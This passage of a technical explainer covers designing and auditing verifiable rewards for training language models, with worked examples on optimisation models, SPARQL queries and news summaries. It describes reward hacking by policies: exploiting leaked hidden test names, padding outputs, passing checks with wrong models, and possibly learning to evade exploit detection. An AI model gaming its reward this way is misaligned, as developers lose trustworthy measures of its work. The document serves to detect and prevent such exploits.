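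Comparing the value with the correct one is a stricter test than checking whether the solver reports success. In *Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026), the solver reported an optimal solution for 4,602 programs, but 338 of them had the wrong value because they described the wrong problem.

A wrong model can also produce the right value. *ORGEval* (2025) gives an example where each car uses two units of production capacity and brings in $50. The wrong model adds a constraint limiting output to 40 cars.

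| Capacity | Correct model | Wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 cars, $2,000 | 40 cars, $2,000 |
| 200 | 100 cars, $5,000 | 40 cars, $2,000 |

A reward based only on the first row is the same for both models. Running each model with several sets of numbers would reveal the extra constraint, much as renaming the trains revealed answers that only listed names. This test would not work for problems that ask only whether a solution exists, because their objective is a constant.

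Lu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but did not measure how often it occurs. A manual review in *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) found four such cases among one model's outputs. The code may also differ from the mathematical description that accompanies it. *OptArgus* (2026) notes that code can omit a group of constraints and still produce the right value. PEARL's reward runs only the code, so it does not guarantee that the written description is correct.

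Database queries allow a similar check. Pfeifer, Banerjee and Usbeck (2026), in *Text-to-SPARQL Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to translate questions about computer science publications into SPARQL, a query language. The prompt supplies the database's identifiers for the people, papers and relations in the question. The main version of the reward is

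$$R = 3R_{\text{exec}} + R_{\text{struct}} + 0.5R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{len}}$$

$R_{\text{exec}}$ is the F1 score between the answers the query returns and the right answers, or −0.5 if the query fails to run. $R_{\text{struct}}$ gives half a point for using all the supplied relations and half for using all the supplied people and papers. The last two terms reward a non-empty query and an output well below the length limit.

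A correct query that satisfies every term scores 5.5. One that returns only wrong answers but satisfies the other terms scores 2.5, and one that also fails to run scores 1.0. A query with the right answers but an incomplete set of identifiers still scores at least 4.5, so the score depends more on what the query returns than on how it is written.

The original model found exactly the right answers to 7% of questions, or 11% if it could reason first. Training with the execution reward raised this to 47%. Adding rewards for resembling a reference query lowered it slightly, to 44%. Supervised training on the reference queries reached 69%, so the main advantage of the execution reward is that it needs only the answers. The main run took about 30 hours on two GPUs, mostly to run queries.

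A wrong query can also return the right answer, especially to a yes-or-no question. Suppose the question is whether two people wrote a paper together in 2019, and the query leaves out the year. It returns "yes" if they wrote one in any year, and that answer is right if they wrote one in 2019. Testing the query on a copy of the database with altered dates would catch the omission.

### Watching the run

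Training may expose faults that the earlier tests missed. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that auditing a model's outputs throughout training led to 305 fixes in 114 collections of environments. Some environments leaked the answer. One returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left the correct repair in the software's version history.

Developers can also change the reward of a confirmed exploit during the run. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) sets it to zero before calculating the group's advantages. If four outputs have rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 and one of the successes is an exploit, this change raises the honest success's advantage from +1 to +1.73 and lowers the exploit's from +1 to −0.58. Confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of outputs throughout training. That figure excludes any exploits the grader missed, so the policy may have learned to avoid detection.

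Kirouane and Petrocheilos fixed their stopping rules before training. They would stop a run if any of these happened:

- The policy's outputs lost most of their variety.
- The average length exceeded twice its starting value.
- The reward rose while more answers lacked the required final line.
- Any term reached its maximum early.

None of these happened. The researchers also trained a control model on the same data with random rewards. The share of answers without the required final line fell from 24.1% to 2.5% with the real reward but only to 22.1% in the control, so the real reward caused most of the change. Accuracy rose by 3.5 points, but the researchers did not count this as a gain because changing only the random seed had moved accuracy by 7.7 points in earlier fine-tuning runs.

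A measure is most useful for detecting exploitation if the reward does not include it. The reward in this run included the final line, so the improvement shows that the policy learned that rule and applied it to new questions. The language of the reasoning was a more independent measure because the reward did not include it. The share of answers with reasoning in Greek held steady at about 98%.

Item counts belong on the list too, since the access-decision explanations became shorter even though they were padded. In their companion study, Arunkumar and colleagues also ended runs after ten consecutive steps without variation in reward.

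When the reward and the independent measure diverge, the developer can return to an earlier version of the model or change the weights of the reward's terms. The developer can't tell from the weights alone which term influences training most, because a term's influence also depends on how much its scores vary within a group of outputs. In one of Rangapur and colleagues' runs, the formatting term became the largest influence within ten steps, and the table scores got worse. They now reduce the weight of a set of terms by up to 70% when the set's scores stop varying. Reweighting can't help on a page where every output fails in the same way.

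### Several judges and an anchor to the starting model

A *reward ensemble* combines the scores of several verifiers, so that an exploit has to work on more than one. The benefit depends on whether the verifiers make different mistakes. The table shows how three language-model judges would perform together if each had the error rates measured for the judge on MATH-500 and their errors were independent.

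| Rule for accepting an answer | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| One judge accepts | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| At least two of three accept | 26.3% | 7.0% |
| All three accept | 3.8% | 41.2% |

If the judges always make the same mistakes, all three rows match the first. Real judges do share mistakes. Majority votes did not reliably stop near-empty answers, and a weak and a strong rubric judge made nearly the same mix of errors. In Rajan's experiments, three votes from one judge were right in 8 of the 15 cases that running the tests could settle, and a single vote was right in 9 of 11. These samples are too small to show that either is better, but repeated votes showed no sign of helping.

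Disagreement between different models is more useful. In Rajan's audit, one reviewing model marked 60 repairs as wrong. A second marked 56 of the same repairs and 32 others. Rejecting only the repairs that both models marked would remove 56, while rejecting those that either marked would remove 92. The 36 repairs on which the models disagreed are the most worth having a person check.

How well an anchor to the starting model works depends on how common the exploit is at the start. For a fixed reward $r$ and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy gives each output $y$ a probability proportional to

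$$\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Suppose an exploit earns 1, everything else earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.2. An exploit that starts at one in a million reaches only 0.015%, but one that starts at 5% reaches 89%. The anchor also holds back improvement, since a right answer that starts at 1% would reach only 60%. With $\beta = 0.04$, the value that both Rangapur and colleagues and Pfeifer and colleagues used, even the one-in-a-million exploit would take over if training continued long enough to find it. GRPO rescales the rewards, so the exact figures would differ there.

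The experiments are consistent with an anchor being useful but limited. It preserved correct claims in long answers, but even with a strong anchor, the smallest summarisation model shrank its summaries to half the reference length. In the study of reward-model overoptimisation, an anchor did no better than stopping training early. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained without an anchor, so one is not always necessary.

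### A summary reward from draft to repair

Suppose a model has to summarise a short news article with four main facts: a fire closed a bridge on Tuesday, nobody was hurt, the cause is unknown, and the bridge should reopen on Friday. The first draft of the reward is

$$R_1 = 0.5K + 0.5P$$

$K$ is the share of four keywords ("fire", "hurt", "unknown" and "reopen") that appear in the summary. $P$ is the share of claims that the article supports, or 1 if there are no claims. The parser reads only the text after the label "Summary:".

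The repaired version uses a model to split the summary into claims and compare their meaning with the article:

$$R_2 = \frac{k - 2u}{4} - 0.05\max(0,\, n-4)$$

Here $k$ is the number of main facts that the summary states, $u$ is the number of claims that the article does not support, and $n$ is the total number of claims. If the label is missing, the program reads the whole output and deducts 0.1.

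| Test output | Draft | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| All four facts, with the keywords | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All four facts, with "blaze" for "fire" and "injured" for "hurt" | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| All four facts, no label | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Two of the facts | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Empty summary | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| All four facts and six true minor details | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Three facts and "the cause is no longer unknown" | 0.875 | 0.25 |
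| The same false summary with six true minor details | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| All four facts, but with Tuesday and Friday swapped | 0.75 | −0.50 |

The draft reward scores the padded false summary higher than the true paraphrase. The repaired reward reverses that order because it counts unsupported claims instead of measuring the fraction of claims that are unsupported, so adding true details does not reduce the penalty for a false one. Adding a guess at a missing fact raises the expected reward only if the guess has more than a 67% chance of being right, or 73% once the summary has four claims. Unlike the threshold under F1, this one does not fall when the rest of the summary is poor.

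An empty summary now scores higher than one with the days swapped. That is reasonable for a news service, but a policy that often gets facts wrong could learn to write nothing. The developer should therefore track the share of empty summaries, along with the number of claims and words.

Both versions still rely on the article being correct. If the goal is a true account of the bridge, and the city publishes a log of road closures, the program can check the dates against the log. A summary that repeats the article's mistake about the reopening would then lose reward. The log may be out of date too, so it needs its own checks.

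During training, people could read 50 summaries of new articles every 50 steps and try to answer questions such as "When did the bridge close?" from the summary alone. If their accuracy fell at two checks in a row while the reward rose, the developer would stop the run, return to the last good version of the model and read the highest-scoring summaries. The developer would add any new exploit to the table of test outputs, and the next version of the reward would have to pass every test in the table before training resumed.
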